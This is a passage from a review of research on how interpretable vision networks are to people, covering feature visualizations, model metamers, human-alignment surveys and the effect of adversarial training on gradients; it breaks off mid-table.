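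If accurate models have more units that are hard to understand even from photographs, the optimizer may be only part of the reason synthetic scores decline. The nine models tested with people showed no such decline with natural exemplars, but nine models with 84 units each may have been too few to reveal it.

The 835 models differ in many ways besides accuracy. For example, units in normalization layers scored lower than those in convolutional layers, so some of the decline may come from the layers that newer designs use. Zimmermann and colleagues avoided this problem by also following a single ResNet-50 through training. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then fell over the remaining 99 passes while its accuracy rose. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colors and shapes, which people understand easily, and later replaces them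 with more complex ones. Wider layers, however, tended to score higher, as the superposition account predicts.

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, found a less consistent trend using different automated measures, which they checked in studies with over 218 people. Vision transformers scored low, but so did smaller and less accurate convolutional networks. A more extensively trained ResNet50 had clearer units than the standard version. Dreyer and colleagues looked only at the layer just before the output, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues averaged over nearly all layers. Both results could be right if longer training makes late layers clearer and earlier ones less clear.

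Neither survey measured optimized images. When Zimmermann and colleagues applied their score to the synthetic images from the nine-model experiment, it again correlated with the human results, at 0.95 across models. Scoring synthetic images for all 835 models would take a lot of computing time, because in 2023 a single batch took between two and 90 minutes to make on a graphics card.

### A flaw in the task, and a different one

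People can do well in the matching task without understanding what a unit responds to. If all the weakly activating references show corn and one of the two photographs also shows corn, the other photograph must be the right answer. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for two of the nine models by replacing the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which contain almost no information about the unit. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on the ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer.

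The original scores were 83% for the ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer, but the transformer scored about 27 points above its new baseline and the ResNet-50 only about 23. Small differences between models in the earlier experiments therefore mean very little. The control used natural references, and nobody has shown how large the effect is for synthetic ones. The effect could inflate those scores too, but it can't easily explain why the robust ResNet-50 gained from its synthetic images while natural exemplars still worked better.

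Because of superposition, single units may also be the wrong things to explain, so Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to split each model's last internal representation into separate features. These features aren't guaranteed to be clearer. In an earlier exploratory test, Zimmermann and colleagues found that two kinds of sparse autoencoder did not systematically improve their automated score.

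Colin and colleagues also replaced the two-choice task with tasks that are harder to answer by elimination. Participants saw a synthetic image of a feature, nine natural exemplars, and heatmaps showing where in each exemplar the feature was active. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. On the scale in the table, 50 means they clicked where activation was average for the photograph, and 100 means they clicked at its peak. Others described the feature in their own words, and the researchers measured how closely independent descriptions of the same feature agreed. The analysis included about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

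| Model | Training data | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images without labels | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images without labels | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images with captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images with captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

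The last four are foundation models, trained on broad data for use in many tasks. All four scored below ViT-B, a supervised model of similar size, although they were more accurate on ImageNet. Participants were most confident in their descriptions for DINOv2, but it had the lowest click score and the least agreement.

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between interpretability and any of three performance benchmarks, and concluded that capability and interpretability are unrelated. Six models are too few to establish that, and the results are as compatible with a moderate decline as with no relationship. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and click scores was −0.48, close to the figure from the survey of 835 models, and every correlation with accuracy or image segmentation was negative. Only the correlations with the third benchmark, which tests whether a model can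 identify which parts of an image belong to the same object, were near zero.

How tightly a feature's activity concentrated in one part of an image predicted click scores better than the model's performance did, with a correlation of 0.91. DINOv3, whose training encourages such local features, was one of the most capable models and also one of the easiest foundation models to interpret. If this holds in more models, how a model is trained may matter more than how capable it is. The nine-model experiment had found no reliable link between a similar property and the scores of individual units, but it compared units within a network, while Colin and colleagues compared averages across networks.

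The effect of model size has been tested least well. In the 2026 study's only comparison of sizes within one design, the larger model did better, as ViT-B had a higher click score and more agreement between descriptions than ViT-S. The largest network in the 2023 experiment had 89 million parameters, although researchers had already built a vision transformer with 22 billion. Colin and colleagues leave open whether the gap between supervised and foundation models persists at larger sizes.

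Their participants also saw synthetic and natural images together, so we can't tell from the scores how much the synthetic ones contributed. Other recent studies ask people to judge synthetic images alone, including *VITAL* (2025), with 58 participants, and *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), with four human raters and two AI raters. These studies were designed to find which synthesis method gives the clearest images, not whether the images get worse as models grow.

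## Human recognition of inputs that a model treats as equivalent

The synthetic images in the matching task push a unit to a very high activation, so they may look strange only because the target is extreme. A metamer only has to reproduce the model's response to an ordinary photograph or sound, so if it comes out as noise, an extreme target can't be the reason.

Metamers reveal a model's invariances, which are the changes to an input that leave the model's response the same. People have invariances too, and can recognize a chair from many angles and in different light. Feather and colleagues reason that if a model ignores only what people ignore when they recognize objects, every metamer of a photograph of a bear should still look like a bear to people, though not necessarily like a natural photograph. They left priors out of their main experiments because a prior can hide a mismatch between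 the model and people.

### Making and checking a metamer

Each search for a metamer ran for 24,000 steps. Because a search can get stuck, every metamer had to pass two checks before anyone saw it. Its activations had to match the original's far better than chance on three measures, with chance estimated from a million random pairs of training examples. The model also had to give the metamer the same label as the original.

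Later stages of a network allow more metamers, because they can't recover a difference that an earlier stage has discarded. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to count the invariances around a given input. If the input consists of d numbers and small changes to it can move the output in r independent directions, then the input can change in d − r independent directions with almost no effect on the output.

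By this count, a classifier that turns a color image of 224 × 224 pixels (150,528 numbers) into 1,000 class scores must ignore at least 149,528 directions. That minimum does not depend on the network's size, but a small network and a large one may ignore different directions.

Feather and colleagues considered the classical test, whether people can tell two stimuli apart, too strict for their purpose, because people can use details irrelevant to recognizing an object. They asked participants to name the category instead. Failing this test rules a model out as an account of human recognition, but passing it means little, because a model that merely copied its input would pass perfectly.

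### From recognizable images to noise

The image experiments used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. Participants saw an image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Each participant saw only one version of each photograph, so nobody could recognize a metamer from having seen the original. The analysis covered 270 people in 12 experiments. People named unaltered photographs correctly about 89% of the time in an earlier laboratory test, and the online participants did at least as well.

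The first five networks were CORnet-S, VGG-19, ResNet50, ResNet101 and AlexNet (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2022, *Model metamers illuminate divergences between biological and artificial neural networks*, an earlier version of the paper). Metamers from early stages closely resembled the original photographs. Human recognition fell from stage to stage, to near chance at the last ones, although each network still recognized its own metamers as well as it recognized the photographs. Many of the late metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers to them showed no reliable pattern.

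Poor optimization doesn't explain the decline. The activations generally matched closely, and the small differences in the match did not predict which metamers people could recognize. Other optimization procedures changed how the images looked, but people still recognized them poorly.

Recognition also dropped sharply for speech, where metamers from the two networks' late stages sounded like noise. Participants heard a two-second clip and typed the word in the middle, choosing from 793 possible words. Both networks began with a fixed stage that imitates how the ear separates frequencies.

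Feather and colleagues then tested two possible causes. The first was training with labels, which might encourage a network to discard everything except the category. They made metamers for four self-supervised models, which learn without labels by giving similar representations to different versions of the same image, such as two crops. Some of these models had more recognizable metamers at intermediate stages, but recognition again approached chance at the final stage. The second possible cause was that ordinary networks rely on texture more than people do. Training on images with altered textures, which makes a network rely more on shape, did not make its metamers easier to recognize.

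### What larger datasets changed

A second experiment with 21 participants is the closest this research comes to a test of scale. It used five models trained on larger datasets, drawn from work on CLIP, vision transformers and learning from about a billion images. Human recognition also declined across the stages of these models. In all ten models, the gap between people and the model was statistically significant and changed significantly from stage to stage.

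Two comparisons among the ten models hold the basic design fixed. ResNet101 has about twice as many layers as ResNet50 but the same training data, and one of the models trained on more data was also a ResNet50. Neither the extra layers nor the extra data solved the problem. This is evidence against the idea that a larger network or more training images would be enough to make networks ignore the same things people do.

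The results from Feather and colleagues are not evidence that metamers become less recognizable with scale. At the last stage, recognition was already near chance for AlexNet, the oldest network, so it could hardly fall further in newer ones. There might be a trend in how early recognition collapses, but stages in different architectures don't correspond. Feather and colleagues statistically compared only models with the same architecture.

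They also compared how recognizable metamers are with a known benefit of larger training datasets, which is that models cope better with images unlike their training photographs, such as line drawings and silhouettes. Across 26 models, including several trained on large datasets, this ability had no significant correlation with how recognizable the metamers were (−0.16 on one benchmark and −0.17 on another). A model can therefore improve in a way that matters in practice without its metamers becoming easier to recognize.

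The experiments did not use a single design across a wide range of model sizes, and they never asked participants to predict what a model would do with a new image. The results also provide little evidence about how a model handles ordinary photographs. Feather and colleagues note that networks like these often classify natural images and sounds much as people do, and that training finds only one of many functions that fit the training data. Those functions can give the same outputs for photographs but different outputs for noise.

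### Adversarial training and two controls

Adversarial training made metamers more recognizable in all five of the vision models where Feather and colleagues first tried it, three versions of ResNet50 and two of AlexNet. This improvement wasn't guaranteed. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore changes that people don't notice, but metamers are unrecognizable because the network ignores changes that people do notice, which the training need not correct.

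To test whether any training on altered images would have the same effect, the researchers also trained networks on random perturbations of the same size. These networks' metamers did not improve in the same way, so the benefit depended on choosing perturbations that cause errors. The reasons are examined further in the controlled comparisons of adversarial training.

The other control was a smoothness prior, which penalizes abrupt changes between pixels. The improved metamers looked less noisy, so the prior alone might have produced the same improvement. It made the metamers of an ordinary AlexNet more recognizable, but less so than adversarial training did, and they remained far less recognizable than photographs. The prior also made the model's activations harder to match, so the metamers became clearer partly because they matched the model less closely. At AlexNet's first stage, only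 2 of 400 metamers passed the checks with the strongest smoothness setting, so the researchers used weaker settings for early stages.

For four of five speech networks, adversarially perturbing the sound wave during training made the inputs that the network treats as equivalent easier for people to recognize. Perturbing the output of the stage that imitates the ear instead improved recognition more, so the raw input isn't always the best place to apply adversarial training.

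Even when models were adversarially trained, people could not fully recognize metamers from the late stages of any of them. The recognition scores may also be somewhat inflated, because people had only 16 categories to choose from, and a severely distorted image can contain enough information to pick the right one.

In *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, Harrington and Deza (2022) used a version of the stricter, classical test. They showed 12 people images made to match photographs at the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50. When the images came from an ordinary network, people could almost always tell them from the originals, wherever they appeared in the field of view. When the images came from an adversarially trained network, performance fell toward chance as they moved away from the center of gaze, though at the center they still looked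 quite different from the originals. Peripheral vision seems to summarize texture instead of recording exact positions, and the robust network may discard similar information.

Self-supervised learning made little difference alone but may also help when combined with adversarial training. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) reports that networks with residual connections, which let information skip layers, tended to match people best when trained with both. The paper identifies problems in how researchers measure shared invariances, and these problems make exact rankings of models less certain.

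### Robustness and recognizability come apart

If robustness itself made metamers recognizable, more robust models should have more recognizable metamers. Across 26 vision models, Feather and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between adversarial robustness and the recognizability of metamers from the final stage. Most of this correlation came from the difference between models with adversarial training and those without. The 17 speech models showed the same pattern, with an overall correlation of 0.63 and no obvious relationship among the adversarially trained models.

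A comparison within the adversarially trained group covered 25 vision models from a public robustness benchmark. The models varied widely in robustness and in how recognizable their metamers were, but the correlation between the two was only 0.31 and not statistically significant (p = 0.099). With 25 models, this result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.6. Robustness could still have a moderate effect, but it doesn't reliably predict which of two adversarially trained models will have more recognizable metamers.

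Two variants of AlexNet allow a more direct comparison, because both are more robust than the standard version even though neither was adversarially trained. LowpassAlexNet blurs its internal signals before reducing their resolution to prevent aliasing, in which fine patterns turn into false coarse ones. VOneAlexNet begins with fixed filters modelled on the primary visual cortex and adds noise to their responses during training. The two were about equally robust, but LowpassAlexNet's metamers were much more recognizable. The benefit of preventing aliasing was largest at intermediate stages and small at the last ones.

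The two measures can differ because a model that gives the same output after changes people don't notice may also do so after obvious ones. Suppose a model labels every image "dog". It is perfectly robust because no change to an image alters its answer, but its final stage treats static and a photograph of a dog as the same.

Another weakness of comparisons between models is that the search may not sample evenly from all of a model's metamers. If it finds odd metamers more easily in one model than another, the difference in recognizability will partly reflect the search. Feather and colleagues know of no reason to think this happened, but could not rule it out.

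### Invariances that other models don't share

If a network ignores something that people notice because its task allows it, other networks trained for the same task should ignore it too. Feather and colleagues tested this by showing each model's metamers to all the others. Other models generally failed to recognize late-stage metamers from the standard ResNet50 and its self-supervised versions, but they did better with metamers from adversarially trained models. Across 219 stages of vision models, the better people recognized a stage's metamers, the better other models tended to recognize them.

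Much of what makes a metamer unrecognizable therefore comes from invariances specific to one network. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these invariances rather than add new ones, which would have made the metamers harder for other models to recognize.

This result may be compatible with the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, in which new classifiers learned from patterns that people can't see. Those classifiers were trained on the optimized images, whereas the models here had not been trained on metamers. An image may contain patterns from which a new network can learn even if existing networks mislabel it. Whether distilled images transfer between architectures is a separate question.

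People might have private invariances too, in which case the noise would not indicate a difference between people and machines. Feather and colleagues could not test this directly, because making a metamer requires access to a system's internal responses. They argue against this possibility because changes in training and architecture greatly reduced private invariances in networks, so a recognition system doesn't need them.

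Other researchers now start from human judgments. In *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026), a generated scene counts as a metamer if someone who saw the original earlier judges the two to be the same. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) gradually changed photographs, in directions taken from an adversarially trained ResNet50, until the eight participants began to notice. Participants missed larger changes in directions from the network's first layer than in directions from later layers, so even a robust network's early layers can register details that people overlook. Because the directions come from the network, this method can't yet show whether each person has private invariances.

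If the noise comes from invariances specific to each network, an input that matches several networks at once should be clearer, because each network would rule out some of the changes that the others ignore. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by switching to a different network every ten steps of a 40,000-step search. One group of networks combined AlexNet, ResNet18, ResNet50 and the much newer ConvNeXt-B, all convolutional. The late-stage metamers from this group were recognizable, whereas those from single networks quickly became unrecognizable.

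The researchers measured recognizability as the share of metamers that about 25 other classifiers labelled correctly. The average for late stages was about 42%, compared with less than 20% in most of their earlier attempts. "Late" means 80% of the way through a network, so this test is easier than one that matches the final stage.

Transformers did not benefit in the same way. Groups of ordinary vision transformers produced images that did not look natural and that other classifiers could not recognize. Groups of adversarially trained transformers produced images that looked remarkably natural, but other classifiers often mislabelled them. Lukas and colleagues suggest that transformers preserve overall texture but lose details that other networks depend on.

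No participants judged these images. Classifiers are a reasonable substitute because their answers closely tracked people's in the earlier experiments, but the robust transformers show that other models can misclassify an image that looks natural to people. An ensemble metamer also explains less about any single network, because the other networks work somewhat like a prior, removing noise by excluding inputs that the network of interest treats as equivalent.

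## Surveys of many models: accuracy against alignment with human vision

Researchers can look for a trend across hundreds of networks by collecting one set of human judgments and having a computer score every network against it. In *Adversarial Alignment* (2023), Linsley, Feng and colleagues did this for adversarial perturbations, which come from the same gradients as optimized explanations.

### Attacks on 283 networks

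The human judgments came from an online game called ClickMe. A player marks the parts of a photograph that seem most useful for recognizing the object, and a neural network predicts what the object is from those parts alone. The combined marks of many players form a map of how important people consider each part of the image. People tend to mark the faces of animals and the wheels and fronts of cars.

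The survey covered 283 networks, including 127 convolutional networks, 123 vision transformers and 15 hybrids. Linsley and colleagues chose 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ClickMe maps, each from a different class. For every photograph and network, they looked for the smallest perturbation that would change the network's answer to any other class. They ran a three-step gradient attack with a size limit ε, lowering ε after each success and raising it after each failure until they closed in on the smallest ε that worked.

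Each network received two scores. Perturbation tolerance is the average size of the successful perturbations. Adversarial alignment is the average rank correlation between each perturbation and the human map for the same photograph. It is positive if the perturbations fall mostly on the parts people marked, and negative if they fall mostly elsewhere.

More accurate networks needed larger perturbations (a rank correlation of 0.70 with ImageNet accuracy), but those perturbations matched the human maps less well (−0.53). EVA giant, a large vision transformer, was the most accurate network at 89.57%. Its alignment was −0.15, and attacks on it mainly changed the background. MixNet-L, a convolutional network with 78.98% accuracy, had an alignment of 0.38.

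EVA giant tolerated perturbations about as large as adversarially trained ResNet-50s did, although it was about 22 percentage points more accurate. A network can therefore become harder to fool without the perturbations that fool it moving onto the object. The adversarially trained networks were a partial exception to the trade-off, because they had high tolerance and moderate alignment but low accuracy.

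A stronger attack might find smaller perturbations than a three-step one. Linsley and colleagues checked this with the much slower Carlini-Wagner attack on 100 networks and 100 photographs. The two attacks gave similar results across networks, with a correlation of 0.71 for tolerance and 0.87 for alignment.

### The neural harmonizer

If accuracy itself forced networks away from the features people use, no training method could improve both. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, tested this with the neural harmonizer, which adds a term to the usual training loss:

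loss = λ₁ · Σᵢ ‖ z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺ ‖ + classification error + λ₂ · Σ θ²

g is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixels, and φ is the human map for the same photograph. Pᵢ blurs and shrinks both maps to a series of coarser scales, so that they must match in outline as well as in detail. The function z rescales each map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the ⁺ sign keeps only the positive values, which mark regions of above-average importance. The last term discourages large weights. Training adjusts the weights θ until the gradient is strongest where people click.

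Fel and colleagues scored how well each network's gradient matched the human maps, as a percentage of the agreement between two halves of the human players. Harmonizing a vision transformer raised its score from 28.7% to 72.6% and its ImageNet accuracy by 4%. Linsley and colleagues later attacked 14 harmonized networks and found that the perturbations matched the human maps better than those of any other network. A harmonized ResNet-50 had a lower perturbation tolerance than an adversarially trained one (14.69 compared with 23.95) but was 14% more accurate.

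The trade-off is therefore avoidable, at least at moderate accuracy. The harmonized networks were between 69% and 79% accurate, so they don't show that a network as accurate as EVA giant could have the same alignment. Part of the improvement also follows from the training method, because the harmonizer trains gradients to match ClickMe maps and the score measures how well perturbations match ClickMe maps of other photographs.

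In a more independent test, Fel and colleagues gave 199 people about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden photograph showed an animal, and varied how much of the important region was visible. When more of the region was visible, a harmonized transformer's accuracy rose much as people's did, although nothing in its training required this.

### Where a perturbation falls and what it looks like

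Alignment with ClickMe measures where a perturbation falls in the image, so a patch of static over a monkey's face can score higher than a clear picture of a banana in the background, even though only the banana would mean anything to a person. Neither survey asked people what they saw in the perturbations.

The score needs careful interpretation even as a measure of location, because people's marks cluster near the center of the image. Fel and colleagues used the average of all the human maps as the prediction for every photograph, regardless of its content. Only 42 of their 84 networks did better than this average map.

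Colin and colleagues provide more direct evidence from the six vision transformers whose features people tried to locate and describe. They found no significant correlation between how well a model's important regions matched those people attend to and how well people understood its features (0.14 for the clicking task and 0.30 for agreement between descriptions). This is weak evidence because it covers only six models, but it does not suggest that this kind of alignment is a good proxy for interpretability.

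The method used to compute a perturbation also affects how it looks. Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021), in *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, argue that a perturbation made for one photograph mostly reflects that photograph. They optimized a single perturbation to push many different images toward the same label, and concentrated it on regions that strongly activated the network's deeper layers. With ordinary, non-robust classifiers, this produced patterns that people could recognize as parts of the target object. A network's gradients therefore contain more than the noise seen in a minimal perturbation, although the extra concentration step may have contributed to the clearer result.

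### Accuracy is confounded with design

Over the past decade, the most accurate vision models have increasingly been transformers. In the survey of 283 networks, transformers tolerated larger perturbations than convolutional networks, and their perturbations were much less aligned with the human maps. The correlation of −0.53 includes both types, so the shift to transformers may explain part of it.

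Non-convolutional networks probably don't account for the whole decline in alignment. Most of the 84 networks in the earlier survey were convolutional, and alignment also fell among the more accurate ones. DenseNet121 had the highest alignment, at 38%. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with the best accuracy (85.8%), reached only 22%, the same as a much older design with 63% accuracy.

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) updated the comparison with hundreds of networks. Alignment with ClickMe first rose with accuracy and then fell, as did two measures of how well networks predict the responses of neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. Among the more accurate networks, architecture, number of parameters and training data did not explain why some predicted neural responses better than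 others. This is evidence against attributing the decline simply to transformers, but its cause has not been identified.

The turning point for ClickMe was an adversarially trained Wide ResNet-50. If adversarial training gave that network its high alignment score, the fall in alignment among more accurate models partly reflects the difference between robust and ordinary networks, not just higher accuracy.

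Published models also differ in their training objectives. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) kept architecture, size and data fixed and varied only the balance between classifying images and modelling which images are likely. Alignment with ClickMe was highest when the weight on modelling images was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The objective alone can therefore change the score, and a survey of published models can't separate its effect from that of scale.

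### Other measures of human similarity

Surveys that use other human judgments give different answers. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues, 2022) tested whether distances inside a network predict human judgments of similarity. In the dataset it used, people saw a small image patch and two distorted copies, and chose the copy that looked closer to the original. An untrained network scored 64.3, and the highest possible score was 73.9 because people disagree with one another.

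Scores rose with accuracy up to a point and then fell. A six-layer ResNet scored 69.1, while the much more accurate EfficientNet-B5 scored 67.2. Kumar and colleagues also trained 722 networks, varying depth, width, training time and other settings, and most of these comparisons showed the same rise and fall. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between published models, because each comparison changes only one setting. The cause remains unclear. Networks with low scores did not necessarily depend more on fine, high-frequency detail, though one might expect them to if faint pixel-level patterns were responsible.

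The decline also appears within transformers alone. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) tested how well transformers match human ratings of distorted photographs. Larger models matched the ratings less well, as did models that had seen the same training images more times. More varied training images made little difference when the total number seen stayed the same.

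Judgments about what objects are, as opposed to how distorted an image looks, don't show this decline. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) used a task in which people see three objects and pick the odd one out. A network's agreement with people was almost uncorrelated with its ImageNet accuracy (correlation 0.099). Model size and architecture had essentially no effect on agreement, but larger, more diverse training datasets and some training objectives improved it.

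*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) used 86 networks to predict the choices of people learning from feedback which objects belonged to a category or earned a reward. Predictions improved with model size (a correlation of 0.48) and with the number of training images (0.52). Harmonized networks did not consistently predict choices better than ordinary ones.

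These surveys mostly compare published models. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, instead trained more than 600 networks, varying size and data separately. As computing power increased, the networks' mistakes in naming objects became more like those of primates, with no sign of a limit, but the networks' ability to predict neural responses levelled off.

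| Survey | Human or primate judgment | Similarity as networks grow or become more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Fel and colleagues | which parts of an image matter | falls among accurate networks |
| Kumar and colleagues | which distorted patch is closer to the original | rises, then falls |
| Hernández-Cámara and colleagues | how distorted a photograph looks | falls |
| Muttenthaler and colleagues | which object is the odd one out | almost no change with accuracy or size |
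| Demircan and colleagues | which object to choose in a learning task | rises with size and data |
| Gokce and Schrimpf | which objects are easily confused | rises with size and data |

The neural results conflict more directly. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) extended the analysis to eight datasets of brain recordings from monkeys and people and found a plateau in all of them, whereas the 2025 update by Linsley, Feng and Serre reports a decline. The methods may explain part of the disagreement. Gokce and colleagues fitted a curve that can level off but can't turn downward, while the reported decline follows the best-scoring networks at each level of accuracy. Gokce and colleagues also plotted their results against scale, while Linsley and colleagues used accuracy.

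Some measures of similarity also have a built-in trade-off with accuracy. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out one in a benchmark that checks whether models and people make errors on the same images. A model must be about as accurate as people to get the best possible score, so one that surpasses them loses points. The paper also reports that blurring the test images made models' errors much more human-like, although the networks themselves stayed the same.

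Demircan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that these measures conflict. Networks that better predicted people's choices in the learning tasks tended to match the ClickMe maps less well (a correlation of −0.48). A network can therefore become more like people in how it groups objects while its gradients correspond less to the parts of an image that people consider important.

The declining measures may not be the more relevant ones, even though optimized inputs depend on those gradients. Colin and colleagues found that people understood features better in models that matched human judgments of broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. On one dataset, this match had a correlation of 0.84 with click scores. Matching people's judgments of fine visual similarity did not predict understanding.

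## Controlled comparisons: does adversarial training restore meaningful inputs?

Published models differ in too many ways for a survey to show why some have more readable gradients than others. A controlled comparison holds the network design and the data fixed and changes only the training. The human experiments included a few pairs of networks matched this way, and the adversarially trained networks gave more helpful feature visualizations and more recognizable metamers. But adversarial training exposes a network to attacks, makes it resist small changes and makes its output vary more smoothly with its input, and any of these could explain the results.

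### Recognizable objects without a prior

Tsipras and colleagues found the effect in 2018 while studying the drawbacks of robustness. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel of a photograph and displayed it as an image, with only scaling and clipping. The image looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained ones it traced edges and other features that people notice.

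They then followed the gradient much further than the training attacks had. For ImageNet photographs, the training attacks could move an image a distance of at most 1 (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes), while the new search could move it up to 40. The result often looked like an example of another class when the network was robust, but like a noisy copy of the original photograph when the network was ordinary.

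Researchers say such a network has perceptually aligned gradients, meaning that following its gradient toward a class changes an image in ways people recognize as that class. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) point out in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that others use the term for gradients that highlight the important parts of a photograph. This is a weaker property, because a gradient can outline a dog in a photograph even if following it from noise wouldn't produce a recognizable dog.

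*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) used one adversarially trained classifier to generate images, fill in missing regions and turn sketches into pictures. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton note in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) that this worked by plain gradient ascent, without the priors that earlier visualizations had needed. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom and colleagues, 2019) argued that a robust network's internal representation is approximately invertible, so an image can be roughly reconstructed from it.

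The effect also appears in networks that label every pixel of a scene. Sandoval-Segura (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, trained such networks adversarially and used them to generate images and fill in missing regions. In nearly all of these studies, the researchers judged the pictures by eye. The difference is easy to see in their examples, but they did not measure how large it looks to other people.

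### Does the training need an adversary?

If exposure to attacks were essential, networks made robust in other ways should still give noise. Kaur and colleagues tested this with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its outputs over many noisy copies of the input:

f̂(x) = average over random noise u of f(x + u)

The noise in each pixel is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet photographs, and each step of the search averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image. The optimized images resembled their target classes but often lacked overall coherence. One image of a solar dish, for example, consisted of several overlapping dishes. Raising σ makes a smoothed classifier more robust but less accurate, and here it also tended to produce a single object instead of scattered parts.

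This seems to conflict with the control experiment by Feather and colleagues, in which random perturbations as small as the adversarial ones did not improve metamers in the same way. The results may differ because Kaur and colleagues used much more noise. Their noise, with a σ of 0.5, has a length of about 194 for a color image of 224 × 224 pixels, compared with 1 for the ImageNet attacks of Tsipras and colleagues. A random change mostly misses the few directions to which a network is very sensitive, so it must be much larger to have a similar effect. Kaur and colleagues also averaged gradients while making the images, which removes some noise directly.

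A short calculation shows what the two methods may have in common. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, approximate the loss near an image by a straight line. The worst loss that an attack of size ε can cause is then

L(x) + ε · ‖∇L(x)‖

The first term is the ordinary training loss, which pushes the network to separate the classes. The second penalizes steep gradients, making the network's output smoother. For small attacks, adversarial training is therefore roughly ordinary training plus a smoothness penalty.

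To test whether both parts matter, Helland and VanHoudnos trained one network architecture on CIFAR-10 in several ways, starting from the same initial weights each time. They then started from noise and followed each network's gradient toward each class for 2,048 steps. Ordinary training gave images that people could hardly identify without knowing the target. Training with an explicit smoothness penalty gave images with recognizable parts, such as tires, antlers and a ship's mast. Adversarial training gave the clearest images.

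When Helland and VanHoudnos made the smoothness penalty extremely large, the network labelled every image "ship". No attack could change that label, and the network's optimized images showed nothing recognizable. Smoothness helps only if the network still distinguishes between the classes. Even among the useful networks, the most robust one seemed to give less recognizable images than two slightly less robust ones, though they judged this by eye too.

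Optimized images of horses also often included a rider. About 20% of the horse photographs in the training set have one, so the images revealed a real pattern in the data. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that clear images from robust networks can be informative as well as attractive.

The smoothness penalty also works on a larger network. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) applied it to Swin-B, a vision transformer, using only unaltered ImageNet photographs. The attacks in the table could change each pixel by up to 4/255 of the brightness range. The last column gives the correlation between gradient strength and the edges in the photograph.

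| Training of Swin-B | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correlation with edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | −0.45 |
| Smoothness penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% | 0.56 |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 56.1% | 0.56 |
| Edge alignment | 76.8% | 35.0% | 0.61 |

The smoothness penalty achieved more than 90% of the robustness of adversarial training with about 60% of the computation, and the gradients of the two networks looked much alike. Earlier attempts had done worse, apparently because they used a common kind of activation function with a sharp corner, where the gradient jumps. A ResNet-50 trained with the penalty and such a function had 6.8% accuracy under attack, compared with 30.0% when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the function with a smooth one. Adversarial training worked about equally well with both functions.

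The network in the last row of the table was trained to concentrate its gradients on edges, without making the gradients smaller. Its gradients matched edges best, yet it was much less robust than the other two networks. Matching edges is also a weak test of meaning, because a gradient that traces every edge will look like the photograph whether or not the network uses those edges to recognize the object.

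### How little robustness is enough

Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) varied the strength of adversarial training instead of replacing it. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, they trained the same network on CIFAR-10 against attacks of different sizes, then tested each version against stronger attacks.

| Largest pixel change in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under attacks up to 4/255 | Under attacks up to 8/255 |
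|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 91.0% | 34.3% | 4.5% |
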